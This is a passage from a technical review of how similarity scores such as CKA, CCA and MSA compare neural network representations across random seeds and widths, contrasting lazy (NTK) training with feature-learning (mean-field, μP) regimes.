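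Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, propose a more sensitive score, metric similarity analysis or MSA. At each input it considers small movements in all directions and asks how much each network's hidden layer stretches them. The squared stretch of one network divided by that of the other varies with the direction. If λ_min and λ_max are its smallest and largest values, the similarity at that input is

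√(λ_min/λ_max),

and MSA is the average over inputs. A rotation of the activations or a common rescaling leaves it unchanged. For the networks with kernels diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 1/4), the squared stretches have ratios of 4 and 1/4, so MSA is 0.25 where the cosine was 0.75. For the two four-item tables it is 0.76 where CKA was 0.99.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino applied MSA to lazy and feature-learning networks with one hidden layer of 500 tanh neurons. The networks had to assign points in a plane, embedded in 100 dimensions, to one of two or five equal sectors around the center. Training minimized cross-entropy for 300 steps with Adam. The two kinds of network differed in the scale of their starting weights, which was 0.1 for feature learning and 10 for lazy training.

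Lazy and feature-learning networks looked nearly identical under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and scores the fit. But MSA between the two kinds was low compared with MSA between seeds of the same kind. The feature-learning networks had stretched the plane near the borders between classes, while the lazy ones kept the mostly random pattern they had before training. Each lazy network stayed close to its untrained version, so its seed remained recognizable.

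Procrustes analysis did detect the difference. Across pairs that differed in seed, task or training regime, it ranked the similarities in the same order as MSA, as did a version of CKA with a nonlinear kernel. But the differences were very small on the Procrustes scale, so a reader who looks only at how close a score is to 1 can be misled.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested only one width, so their experiment does not show how the similarity between lazy seeds depends on width. Five hundred neurons may also be enough for differences between seeds to average out when the inputs vary in only two dimensions, which would help explain the high Procrustes scores. MSA may average over far fewer neurons, because it depends on the slopes of the activations. If the scale of 10 is the standard deviation of each hidden weight, a neuron's summed input (before its bias) has a standard deviation of 10 for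 a point at distance 1 from the center. Only about 8% of the neurons, or 40 of the 500, then receive a sum between −1 and 1, where tanh is still fairly steep. A lazy layer can therefore be wide enough for random differences between seeds to average out in its activations while they remain noticeable in its slopes.

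## Image networks of growing width, trained and untrained

The claim that wider networks end up more alike comes from experiments on ordinary image classifiers that were not set up to train lazily. These classifiers are convolutional networks, whose neurons are called filters. Each filter applies the same weights to every small patch of the image. A layer's width is its number of filters.

### Samples of 128 filters

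Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, each from its own seed. They had reason to expect wider networks to be more similar. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network does well because it probably contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights, and several large networks might all contain the same one.

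Each network had eleven convolutional layers. Morcos and colleagues started with 64 filters in the first layer and 512 in the last, then multiplied every layer's width by the same factor. They used 13 factors from 0.25 to 7, so the last layer had between 128 and 3,584 filters.

Their score comes from canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. This method finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, which gives a list of correlations ρ_1, ρ_2, and so on. The distance between the two layers is

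1 − Σ α_i ρ_i,

where the weights α_i add up to 1 and are larger for directions that account for more of the first network's activations. A distance of 0 means that a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image, so a filter contributed one number per image.

The average distance between seeds fell from about 0.47 in the narrowest networks to 0.28 in the widest. Test accuracy rose with width, and its correlation with the distance was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance could therefore predict test accuracy without a validation set. But both quantities changed with width, so the correlation might not hold among networks of equal width.

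Morcos and colleagues compared only 128 randomly chosen filters from the last layer of each network, whatever its width. This matters because comparing more filters can raise the measured similarity even without training. For example, if untrained linear filters receive inputs that vary equally along 4,000 directions, the average squared canonical correlation between two sets of p filters is p/4,000. For whole layers, it would rise from 0.03 with 128 filters to 0.90 with 3,584, but for samples of 128 filters it stays at 0.03 at every width. The trend they found therefore cannot come from comparing more neurons in wider networks. They add that sampling should, if anything, overstate the distance between wide networks, because it leaves out more of their filters.

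Averaging can still have an effect in the earlier layers, which became wider. If those layers produce nearly the same kernel in A and B, the filters in the last layer are independent draws from the same distribution in both networks. This should make the two sets of filters somewhat more alike as the width grows, but only up to a point, since 128 random draws in each network still span different directions. Morcos and colleagues mention that the distance should go to zero in the infinite-width limit, but that requires the number of compared filters to grow too.

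### The same networks before training

Morcos and colleagues also measured the untrained networks at every width.

| | CCA distance, narrowest | CCA distance, widest | Fall with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Trained | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Reduction due to training | 0.20 | 0.35 | |

The untrained distance falls slightly and levels off at around 1,000 filters, as expected from averaging in the earlier layers. The trained distance falls almost five times as much, so averaging over random starting weights accounts for only a small part of the trend. In lazy networks, the two rows would be nearly the same.

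Averaging over trained filters could account for more of the similarity between seeds, because kernels can also concentrate in wide networks that learn features. Training can reduce the number of neurons that averaging requires. Suppose a trained layer responds mainly to an image's class, and the ten classes are equally far apart. After centering, the layer's effective dimension D is 9, and the formula for Gaussian neurons gives a CKA of 0.93 between two seeds with 128 neurons each, compared with 0.56 for D = 100. But the formula assumes that both networks have the same expected kernel, and a kernel organized by class can only come from training.

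### Whole layers

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the width experiment with CKA. Their networks had eight convolutional layers, all with the same number of filters, and they compared ten networks on the CIFAR-10 test images. The CKA between networks of the same width approached 1 as the width grew. Early layers neared their highest CKA at smaller widths than later layers did.

Averaging over neurons could produce both results, because the comparisons were between whole layers. Two random layers also approach a CKA of 1 as they widen, with a gap of about (1 + D)/N. First-layer filters have few weights, so relatively few of them are enough for the differences to average out, while later filters combine many channels and need more neurons.

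Another of their results is harder to explain by averaging. Networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest networks. Suppose instead that the kernels at every width fluctuated around one common kernel. For layers of widths N and M, the expected CKA would then be about

1/√((1 + (1 + D)/N)(1 + (1 + D)/M)),

since the noise in each table lowers the score separately. Replacing one of two narrow networks with a wide one would raise the score. With D = 100, two layers of 100 neurons would score 0.50, and a layer of 100 against a layer of 10,000 would score 0.70. Kornblith and colleagues found the reverse, so the typical kernel in their networks must itself have depended on width. Random starting weights alone should make it depend on width only weakly, which leaves training as the likelier cause.

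Kornblith and colleagues also questioned the weighted CCA score that Morcos and colleagues used. They trained ten networks of one design and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. The best match should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time and weighted CCA 11.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among nine layers. This does not invalidate the width trend, since Morcos and colleagues always compared the same layer and used far fewer numbers per image. But it is a reason not to treat their distances as a general scale of similarity.

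### Large networks that disagree

Larger networks are not always more alike across random seeds. Kornblith and colleagues built deeper networks by repeating layers, and accuracy fell from 94.8% with 18 layers to 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had nearly the same kernel as the last layer. When a simple classifier was trained on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

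In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) found such blocks of nearly identical layers in very wide networks as well as very deep ones. The blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, and a single direction of variation dominated the activations inside them. Layers outside the blocks were often similar across networks, but the blocks differed from one seed to another.

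If one direction carries almost all the variance, the effective dimension is close to 1, and even a layer of 100 neurons would have an expected CKA of about 0.98 with any other layer that had the same expected kernel. A low score in a wide layer therefore means that the seeds settled on different directions, not that the layer had too few neurons. In very wide lazy networks, the seeds would not settle on different directions.

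### Evidence on whether the networks were lazy

None of these width experiments tracked the NTK during training, but several comparisons give evidence about whether the networks were lazy. Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten trained on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ten untrained ones. The early layers of the two trained groups were similar to each other but much less similar to those of the untrained networks. A wide lazy network would be about as similar to untrained networks as to trained ones.

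In a layer of 64 units just before the output, two trained networks were similar along only about ten directions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. There is no reason to expect that number from random weights. In a different network, CKA within single classes was similar to CKA over all images, so networks from different seeds also represented differences between images of the same class similarly. That similarity could come from learned features or from the shared inputs.

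Morcos and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled-label check. They trained five networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and five on one shared set of random labels. Both groups reached nearly zero training loss.

| Layers | Correct labels, between seeds | Random labels, between seeds | Correct against random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Similar | Equally similar | Equally similar |
| Later | More similar | Less similar | About as similar as random-label pairs |

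All three comparisons gave the same result only in the early layers, whereas in wide lazy networks they would do so at every depth. Morcos and colleagues suggest that early layers learn edge detectors and other features useful for any labels. But early layers that barely changed during training would also give the same result, so this experiment alone cannot rule out laziness there. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks makes laziness in those layers less likely, at least for networks like theirs.

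Networks can fit the same labels without developing similar later layers. The five networks trained on random labels all memorized the same assignment of labels to images, but their later layers were no more similar to one another than to those of networks trained on the correct labels. Their final outputs agreed on the training images but not on the test images.

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design with different seeds and learning rates, and compared their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, although all had similar training loss. In lazy training with small steps, the learning rate would change only the speed of training, not the kernel.

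The training method also makes laziness unlikely in the width experiment. Morcos and colleagues used Adam with a default learning rate of 0.001. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at each step. A filter near the end of the standard network has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. If they start with the common standard deviation of √(2/4,608) ≈ 0.021, 21 steps in one direction move a weight by its typical starting size. In the widest network, 8 such steps are enough, and training lasted about 156,000 steps. With the NTK scaling, by contrast, a weight's movement relative to its starting size shrinks as the network widens.

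### Similarity between untrained networks

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, use a stricter score and reach a less favorable conclusion about convergent learning. They look for a group of neurons in A and a group in B that can reproduce each other. Each neuron's list of activations must match some weighted sum of the lists in the other group, with an error of at most ε times the list's norm. To find the largest such pair of groups, they start with all neurons, remove any that the other network's remaining neurons cannot reproduce, and repeat until there are none left to remove. The score is the share of neurons that remain.

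Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each design, including several VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and a VGG network on ImageNet. The similarity score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in those of the deeper networks. Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher. Wang and colleagues say that layers near the input are similar because the networks receive the same images and each filter has few weights, and that layers near the output are similar because accurate networks must give nearly the same answers. Neither explanation requires the networks to have learned the same intermediate features.

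They also compared two untrained networks and found some similarity, which they attribute to both networks having many neurons whose starting weights were drawn from the same distribution. An untrained network and a trained one were much less similar. Training therefore moved the activations away from the random pattern the seeds shared, which again suggests that these networks were not lazy.

The score depends on width differently than CKA does. If the neurons are random and linear and the inputs vary equally along 1,000 directions, the N neurons of B span N dimensions of that space, so the error in reproducing a neuron of A is about √(1 − N/1,000) of that neuron's length.

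| Width N | Typical error | Share of neurons matched at ε = 0.5 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.71 | Almost none | 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.45 | Almost all | 0.44 |

In untrained networks, a moderate increase in width raises the score from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while CKA rises only slightly. Networks can therefore score near zero even when they agree substantially along the main directions, because small directions also count toward the error. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their networks had learned different representations or whether the score was the wrong measure.

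### Shared features across 162 vision models

Another test is to compare networks that differ in design as well as seed, so that their agreement cannot depend on identical layers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models, including convolutional networks and transformers trained on many datasets and tasks. The researchers showed each model 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output.

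For each model, Mahner and colleagues computed a table of similarities between all pairs of photographs and approximated it by WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column, which they call a dimension, contains one number for each photograph. One column might have high values for animals, for example, and another for red objects.

They then paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its partners in the other models, adjusted so that chance overlap gives about 0. Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions, and the median for the full set of models was 0.22.

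Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale. The pixel result is evidence against the simplest version of the shared-input explanation, in which models agree because they preserve the similarities between the images themselves. Universality depends on the set of models used for comparison. All but one of the 162 were trained, so an untrained network scores low if it has little in common with trained ones. Two untrained networks could still resemble each other, as Wang and colleagues found.

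Mahner and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images for different tasks. Average universality varied with the type of task, from 0.05 to 0.12. Recognizing objects and scenes gave the highest scores, while removing noise from images gave the lowest of any single task. The shared architecture and random starting weights therefore did not determine the dimensions on their own.

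Universality did not reliably correlate with the number of parameters (r = 0.08). This is only a weak test of averaging, because the parameter count depends on depth as well as width, and the models differed in many other ways.

Mahner and colleagues also compared the models with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted this activity better (r = 0.74). They were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices with 42% accuracy and the less universal half with 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

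A macaque's neurons do not come from a network's distribution of starting weights, so averaging over that distribution cannot explain this agreement. Common properties of the photographs might still contribute. In a further experiment, additional training on human similarity judgments increased both universality and the match to brain activity and behavior in eight of nine models, which suggests that the agreement also depends on something training can change.

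The agreement between models was still far from complete. Removing a model-specific dimension worsened the approximation of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. Much of each table therefore consists of structure that other models do not share.

### Three comparisons at every width

The untrained control for whole layers is incomplete because Kornblith and colleagues showed the similarity between untrained networks for an 18-layer design, but not across the widths in their main experiment. Measuring CKA between pairs of untrained networks at every width would show how much of its rise with width comes from averaging over random weights.

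If networks are wide enough, two untrained networks from different seeds can have a CKA close to 1, and so can two trained ones, even when training changes the kernel. An experimenter would therefore also need to compare trained networks from some seeds with untrained networks from others.

| Pair of seeds | Lazy training, growing width | Feature learning toward one common kernel, growing width |
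|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| Both trained | Approaches 1, close to the untrained score at each width | Approaches 1 |
| One trained, one untrained | Approaches 1, close to the untrained score at each width | Levels off below 1 |

The three scores can also separate the effect of training from the noise at finite width. Let U be the CKA between untrained networks, T the CKA between trained ones, and X the CKA between a trained network and an untrained one from another seed. If the neurons in each layer behave like independent draws, the noise lowers X by a factor of about √(TU). The cosine between the average kernels before and after training is then approximately

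c = X/√(TU).

For example, U = 0.90, T = 0.95 and X = 0.60 give c = 0.65, so training has changed the kernel considerably, even though both same-stage scores are high. In a lazy network, c would be close to 1 at every width. A value well below 1 therefore rules out lazy training, but a value near 1 does not prove it, because a small learned change may barely affect the cosine, as in the example with the canary and the salmon. The missing untrained scores for the networks of Kornblith and colleagues could be computed from new random weights at each width, without further training.

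## Very wide networks that do learn features

Wide networks that learn features also give similar results across random seeds because of averaging over neurons, but in these networks the averages converge to values that depend partly on the labels.

### An output factor of 1/N

The mean-field scaling multiplies the running example's output by 1/N instead of 1/√N, and its learning rate by N. This corresponds to an output scale of γ = √N, so the ratio γ₀ = γ/√N is 1 at every width.

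The speed of a hidden weight is proportional to the output factor times the learning rate. This product is 1/√N in the NTK scaling and 1 in the mean-field scaling. Each weight's movement is multiplied by the output factor again when it reaches the output, which sums the contributions of N neurons, so the output changes at a speed of order 1 in both scalings.

| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
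|---|---|---|
| Output factor | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate | η | ηN |
| Size of the output before training | order 1 | order 1/√N |
| Speed of the output | order 1 | order 1 |
| Movement of each hidden weight vector | order 1/√N | order 1 |

Both networks fit their labels in a similar time, but only the mean-field network has to move its hidden weights far. Its initial output also vanishes as N grows, and Yang and Hu prove that the same is true in every feature-learning limit of the family of scalings they study. The random initial function that makes lazy networks' predictions differ between seeds therefore disappears without having to be subtracted.

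Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends the mean-field scaling to networks with several hidden layers. The weights between hidden layers start with a standard deviation of 1/√N, as in the NTK scaling once its factors are included. The output weights start at 1/N instead of 1/√N, and the effective learning rate between hidden layers is N times the NTK value. "Maximal" means that every layer learns as much as stability allows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that any larger scale would make the activations or their updates grow without bound as the network widens.

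Yang and Hu show that with the default scaling in common software, the learning rate must shrink as 1/N to keep training stable, which leads to a fixed kernel in the limit. In their tests on ReLU networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the highest usable learning rate fell as 1/N with the default scaling but stayed constant with μP. The result concerns only the limit, so a default network of ordinary width can still learn features. Researchers are still working out μP for new designs, as in *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026).

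Yang and Hu compared the two kinds of limit on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in text. In the NTK limit, the lists for US cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, cities and states separated in a plot of the lists, more clearly in wider networks. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that the NTK limit had an accuracy very close to zero on analogy questions such as "what to a queen is as a man to a woman?"

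Two wide NTK networks would still agree about these words. If every word keeps its own independent random list of numbers, the feature kernel approaches a table in which each word is similar only to itself, regardless of the seed.

### Neurons that share only an error signal

In the lazy case, the hidden neurons stay close to their independently drawn starting values, so their average concentrates. When the neurons move substantially and all respond to the same errors, they could become dependent on one another, and their averages might then stop concentrating. Bordelon and Pehlevan show why the averages still concentrate in a sufficiently wide network.

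For the running example with a general γ₀, and r_μ again the remaining error on example μ, gradient descent gives

dw_i/dt = γ₀ a_i Σ r_μ φ′(w_i·x_μ) x_μ,

da_i/dt = γ₀ Σ r_μ φ(w_i·x_μ).

Neuron i's equations contain its own weights, the training inputs and the errors, but not the weights of any other neuron. The other neurons affect it only through the errors, which depend on the output

f(x) = (1/(γ₀N)) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x).

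This is an average over all neurons, so each neuron's contribution vanishes as N grows. Suppose the errors follow the same course r_μ(t) for every seed. Each neuron then starts from its own random draw and evolves independently under the same rule, so the average over neurons concentrates at every moment. This makes the output, and therefore the errors, the same for every seed, which is consistent with the assumption.

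Each neuron in a wide network is therefore an independent draw from one random process, and the seed determines only which draws a network gets. The labels affect the process through the errors, so training on different labels changes the distribution of the neurons and the kernel, which is an average over the neurons. When γ₀ is 0, the errors drop out of the equations and the distribution does not change during training.

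In deeper networks, each layer receives a random signal whose covariance is the previous layer's feature kernel, and the random matrices that produce this signal also carry the error signal back. To solve the resulting equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, draw sample neurons from the process those kernels define, compute new kernels from the sample, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. Their derivation uses physics methods that are not fully rigorous, but Yang and Hu rigorously derived the same process for γ₀ = 1. Both results assume that the training time and the number of examples stay fixed while the width grows.

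Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the theory with tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual kernels was close to 1 from a width of about 500. At a given width, later layers deviated more from the theory because noise in one layer's feature kernel passes on to the next.

### A feature-learning kernel that can be calculated

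For a linear network, the final kernel has a simple form. Let φ leave its input unchanged, and train on P perpendicular inputs of length 1 with labels y. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the feature kernel of an infinitely wide network goes from the identity table I to

Φ = I + (√(1 + γ₀²‖y‖²) − 1) yyᵀ/‖y‖².

Training increases the table only in the direction of the label vector y. With eight inputs, four labeled 1 and four labeled −1, ‖y‖² is 8. For γ₀ = 1 the square root is 3, so training adds yyᵀ/4 to the table. The entry for two different inputs, which was 0 before training, becomes 0.25 if their labels agree and −0.25 if they differ.

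The equations for a single neuron show what comes from the seed. Let u be the neuron's initial response along the label pattern and a its initial output weight, both standard Gaussian. At the end of training, its response along the pattern is

√2 u + a.

The labels and γ₀ determine the coefficients √2 and 1, which are the same for every neuron and seed, while u and a are random. Neuron 7 of network A and neuron 7 of network B therefore still have unrelated responses. But the squared response (√2 u + a)², averaged over many neurons, is close to 2 + 1 = 3 in both networks, up from close to 1 before training.

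The CKA between two infinitely wide networks can be calculated from these tables. In the last row below, the second set of labels is also balanced and agrees with the original set on exactly half of the inputs.

| Pair of seeds, infinite width | Lazy training | Feature learning, γ₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | 1 | 1 |
| Both trained on the same labels | 1 | 1 |
| One trained, one untrained | 1 | 0.88 |
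| Trained on different labels | 1 | 0.73 |

The comparison that experimenters make most often, between two networks trained on the same labels, gives 1 in both columns.

Varying the width does not distinguish the columns either. Training lowers the effective dimension D of the centered table from 7 to 5.4. For 50 neurons, the formula for Gaussian neurons therefore gives a CKA between seeds of 0.86 before training and 0.89 after. The formula leaves out the noise in the shared error signal, but in both cases the gap to 1 shrinks roughly as 1/N. This scaling therefore suggests averaging, but it can't be used to tell whether the averaged neurons have learned anything.

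### How feature learning changes the seed noise

At finite width, the errors r_μ(t) differ slightly between seeds, and in a feature-learning network these differences feed back into the kernels. The feedback can reduce the noise, as one can see in the linear network with a single training example of length 1 and label y. During training, the quantity

K² − 4γ₀²f²

stays constant, where K is the NTK entry K(x₁, x₁) for the training input x₁ and f is the output there. The starting output is small, so the final value is very nearly

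K = √(K₀² + 4γ₀²y²),

where K₀ is the value before training. K₀ varies between seeds around a mean of 2, with a standard deviation of 2/√N. The term 4γ₀²y² is the same for every seed, so the larger it is, the less the random part matters. For N = 256 and y = 1, the results are as follows.

| γ₀ | Typical final K | Standard deviation between seeds | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (lazy) | 2.00 | 0.125 | 6.3% |
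| 1 | 2.83 | 0.088 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6.32 | 0.040 | 0.6% |

In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan find the same effect in nonlinear networks. When their 1,000 tanh networks learned features from a single example, the variance of the NTK across seeds first rose and then fell below its starting value. The final predictions at a test input also had lower variance when feature learning was stronger.

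The temporary rise may occur because, as in the linear network, seeds with a larger NTK learn faster, so halfway through training they have a larger output, which enlarges their NTK further. This advantage disappears once every network has fitted the label. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute the reduction to feedback between the kernel and the errors over time. They report that the variance from the neurons' separate draws grows with γ₀, so individual neurons do not become more uniform.

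The noise grows with the number of training examples. In two-layer linear networks of width N trained on P perpendicular inputs, each example's error has its own fluctuation, and the total variance of the training error grows as P/N even if the overall size of the labels stays fixed. Most of this variance is then in directions unrelated to the labels. Stronger feature learning reduced this variance too, but the theory's leading approximation failed once P was comparable to N.

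Depth has a mixed effect. In linear networks of depth 4, noise in the feature kernels built up from layer to layer. Stronger feature learning widened the gap between early and late layers and produced higher peaks in the variance of the training error. But the kernels also grew, and by the end of training, the variance of the NTK relative to its squared mean was lower in networks that learned features more strongly. Scores such as CKA ignore a kernel's overall size, so they depend on relative noise.

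Bordelon and Pehlevan tested ReLU convolutional networks of depth 6 on CIFAR-10, with γ₀ = 0.2 and eight seeds at each width. At the same training step, wider networks varied more between seeds, but only because they were further along in training. At the same training accuracy of the averaged predictions, wider networks consistently varied less. At width 64, increasing γ₀ reduced the variance of the outputs between seeds and left accuracy about the same.

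Narrow networks also trained more slowly, even after their predictions were averaged over all eight seeds. The fitted training speed followed a straight line in 1/N at large widths but curved away from it at widths of about 100 and below. Averaging over seeds removes the random part of the difference between narrow and wide networks, but not this systematic difference in training speed.

### The crossover between the two regimes

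Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied width and output scale separately. They subtracted each network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by a factor α, which is 1/γ in the present notation. They trained their main networks, which had three hidden layers and a smooth version of ReLU, on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing divided into two classes, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude.

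Test-error curves for different widths had the same shape, up to a shift and a stretch, when plotted against α√N, which is 1/γ₀. The crossover between regimes occurred at α of order 1/√N, where the NTK changed during training by about as much as its initial size.

In the feature-learning regime, the relative change in the NTK grew roughly as γ₀^1.3. A rough argument by Geiger and colleagues gives an exponent of 2L/(L + 1) for L hidden layers, which is 1.5 for three layers and 1 for one layer. The formula for the linear network at large γ₀ also has an exponent of 1. In the lazy regime, the change was proportional to γ₀, whereas Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that it scales as γ₀² at infinite width. Finite width or the large training set may explain the difference.

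With 1,000 training images, the variance of the output over 20 seeds fell as 1/N in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes, so the rate at which disagreement between seeds falls with width was not enough to distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues attribute the variance to noise in the initial NTK for lazy networks, and to the averaging over neurons for networks that learn features.

Averaging the predictions of 20 seeds gave a test error nearly independent of width in each regime. Wider networks did better in these experiments mainly because they varied less between seeds. But when α√N was below 10⁻⁴ (γ₀ above 10,000), the variance between seeds grew sharply and the test error rose.

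Fully connected networks usually had a lower test error with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better with feature learning. The disagreement between seeds can therefore shrink with width whether or not feature learning helps with the task.

Geiger and colleagues also used the NTK from the end of training as a fixed kernel to learn the task again. The test error was essentially the same as the network's. In a feature-learning network, that kernel has already adapted to the labels.

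### Agreement across widths in larger networks

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether larger networks with μP behave like their infinite-width limit. They trained ResNets on images and transformers on text, mostly without repeating data, and used the widest network of each kind as a stand-in for infinite width.

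| Task | Width at which training closely matched much wider networks | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million images like those in CIFAR-10) | about 128 | one pass through the data |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes, with altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | about 4,000 | one pass |

As width increased, the networks approached the widest one in their outputs on individual test examples as well as in their loss. The transformers' attention matrices, which determine how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, also approached those of the widest network. The CKA between each network's feature kernel and the widest network's rose toward 1.

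Vyas and colleagues also examined the inputs to neurons in the last block of eight ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-5m. These inputs followed a Gaussian distribution before training. Training shifted the distribution and made it clearly non-Gaussian, but it was still nearly the same at different widths. One would expect this if the neurons of every wide network are draws from one process that training has changed.

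They did not find the same consistency with the NTK scaling. Under that scaling, widening a network also makes it lazier, so trained networks of different widths tend toward different kernels. If feature learning also weakened with width in the networks Kornblith and colleagues studied, this may explain why they found that networks resembled others of the same width more than they resembled the widest ones.

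In larger experiments on harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks did not match a single wide one, so seed noise was not the only cause. The average prediction of narrow networks also differed from that of wide ones. Geiger and colleagues had found almost no such gap, but they trained on small two-class problems until the networks fitted every example.

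The loss late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 followed a power law in the width. The exponent depended on the task and was far from 1, the value that a small correction to the infinite-width limit would give. Repeated data also weakened the agreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 50,000 images with half of the labels corrupted, the variance between seeds was much larger than with clean labels, and some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wide ones.

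### Networks trained on different samples

Two seeds trained on the same examples also share any errors in the labels. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, instead give each network its own sample from the same source. Each label is w*·x + ε, where w* is a fixed vector shared by both samples and ε is random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the variance of the entries of w* divided by the variance of ε.

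The networks are linear with one hidden layer, and training starts from small weights. Each hidden layer then responds to essentially a single direction in the input space, its estimate of w*. With n examples and d input dimensions, Umar and Laio find that the correlation between the two networks' directions is

ρ = S/(S + d/(n − d)) for n > d, and

ρ = (n/d) S/(S + d/(d − n)) for n < d.

| Examples per input dimension, n/d | ρ for S = 1 | ρ for S = 5 |
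|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The correlation vanishes at n = d, the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every label exactly. The training inputs vary very little along some directions there, and fitting the noise along those directions requires very large weights. The noise differs between the two samples, so these large weights differ between the two networks and obscure the direction that both should have learned. Umar and Laio's derivation assumes that the two samples have the same principal directions, and its result matched simulations with d = 200 and 100 hidden neurons.

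They measure agreement by how well an input's nearest neighbors in one network predict its neighbors in the other. In the linear case, this score depends only on ρ. CKA on many test inputs would be about ρ², or 0.69 for S = 5 and n/d = 2. The formula does not include the number of hidden neurons, so widening the networks would not make them more similar. Two very wide lazy networks would have a CKA near 1 in every row of the table, because neither the labels nor the choice of training examples affects a frozen feature kernel.

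ReLU networks with 20 hidden neurons also agreed more when the labels were less noisy. Their agreement dipped, though not to zero, when the number of examples was close to the number of weights. Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, where they added noise by replacing labels at random. But both networks in each pair started from the same weights, so that experiment shows how agreement depends on the data, not on the seed.

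Networks that agreed more closely did not always perform better. Among ReLU networks with more examples than weights, the hidden layers agreed much more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was high, but test error hardly depended on that ratio.

Wide feature-learning networks trained from different seeds agree because each one averages over many neurons, and learning determines what they agree on. In the example with eight inputs, this averaging gives two wide networks the same variance along the label pattern. That variance is 3 instead of 1 because both networks learned the labels.

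## Similarity scores corrected for the number of neurons and for chance

CKA can be low between two narrow random layers even though their neurons come from the same distribution. It can also be high between two unrelated layers if the comparison uses few inputs. Researchers have developed corrections for both errors. In lazily trained networks, these corrections measure how much of the rise in CKA with width comes from sampling neurons, but not whether the networks learned anything.

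### Neurons compared with themselves

Plain CKA between two random layers is lower when the layers are narrow because the norm of each table includes pairs that match a neuron with itself. With 100 Gaussian neurons and an effective dimension D of 100, these self-pairs are 1% of the pairs but contribute about half of the squared norm of A's table.

Chun and colleagues leave these pairs out. Their correction for neurons replaces A's squared norm with

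H_AA = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} (s_i·s_j)²,

and B's with the corresponding H_BB, where s_i is again the list of neuron i's centered activations on the P inputs. It then divides the unchanged top of the CKA formula, H_AB, by √(H_AA H_BB). For two seeds of one random layer, all three quantities have the same expected value at any width, so the corrected score is close to 1 even when the layers are narrow.

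The corrected score can exceed 1 because it is no longer the cosine of an angle. It can also be undefined in very narrow layers, for example when A has just two neurons and their activation lists are perpendicular, which makes H_AA 0.

Inputs cause a similar problem in the opposite direction. Every input resembles itself in both networks, which raises plain CKA, whereas self-paired neurons lower it. Chun and colleagues handle the inputs with a method by Song and colleagues (2012), which writes the average product of two centered kernels k and h in terms of the uncentered ones:

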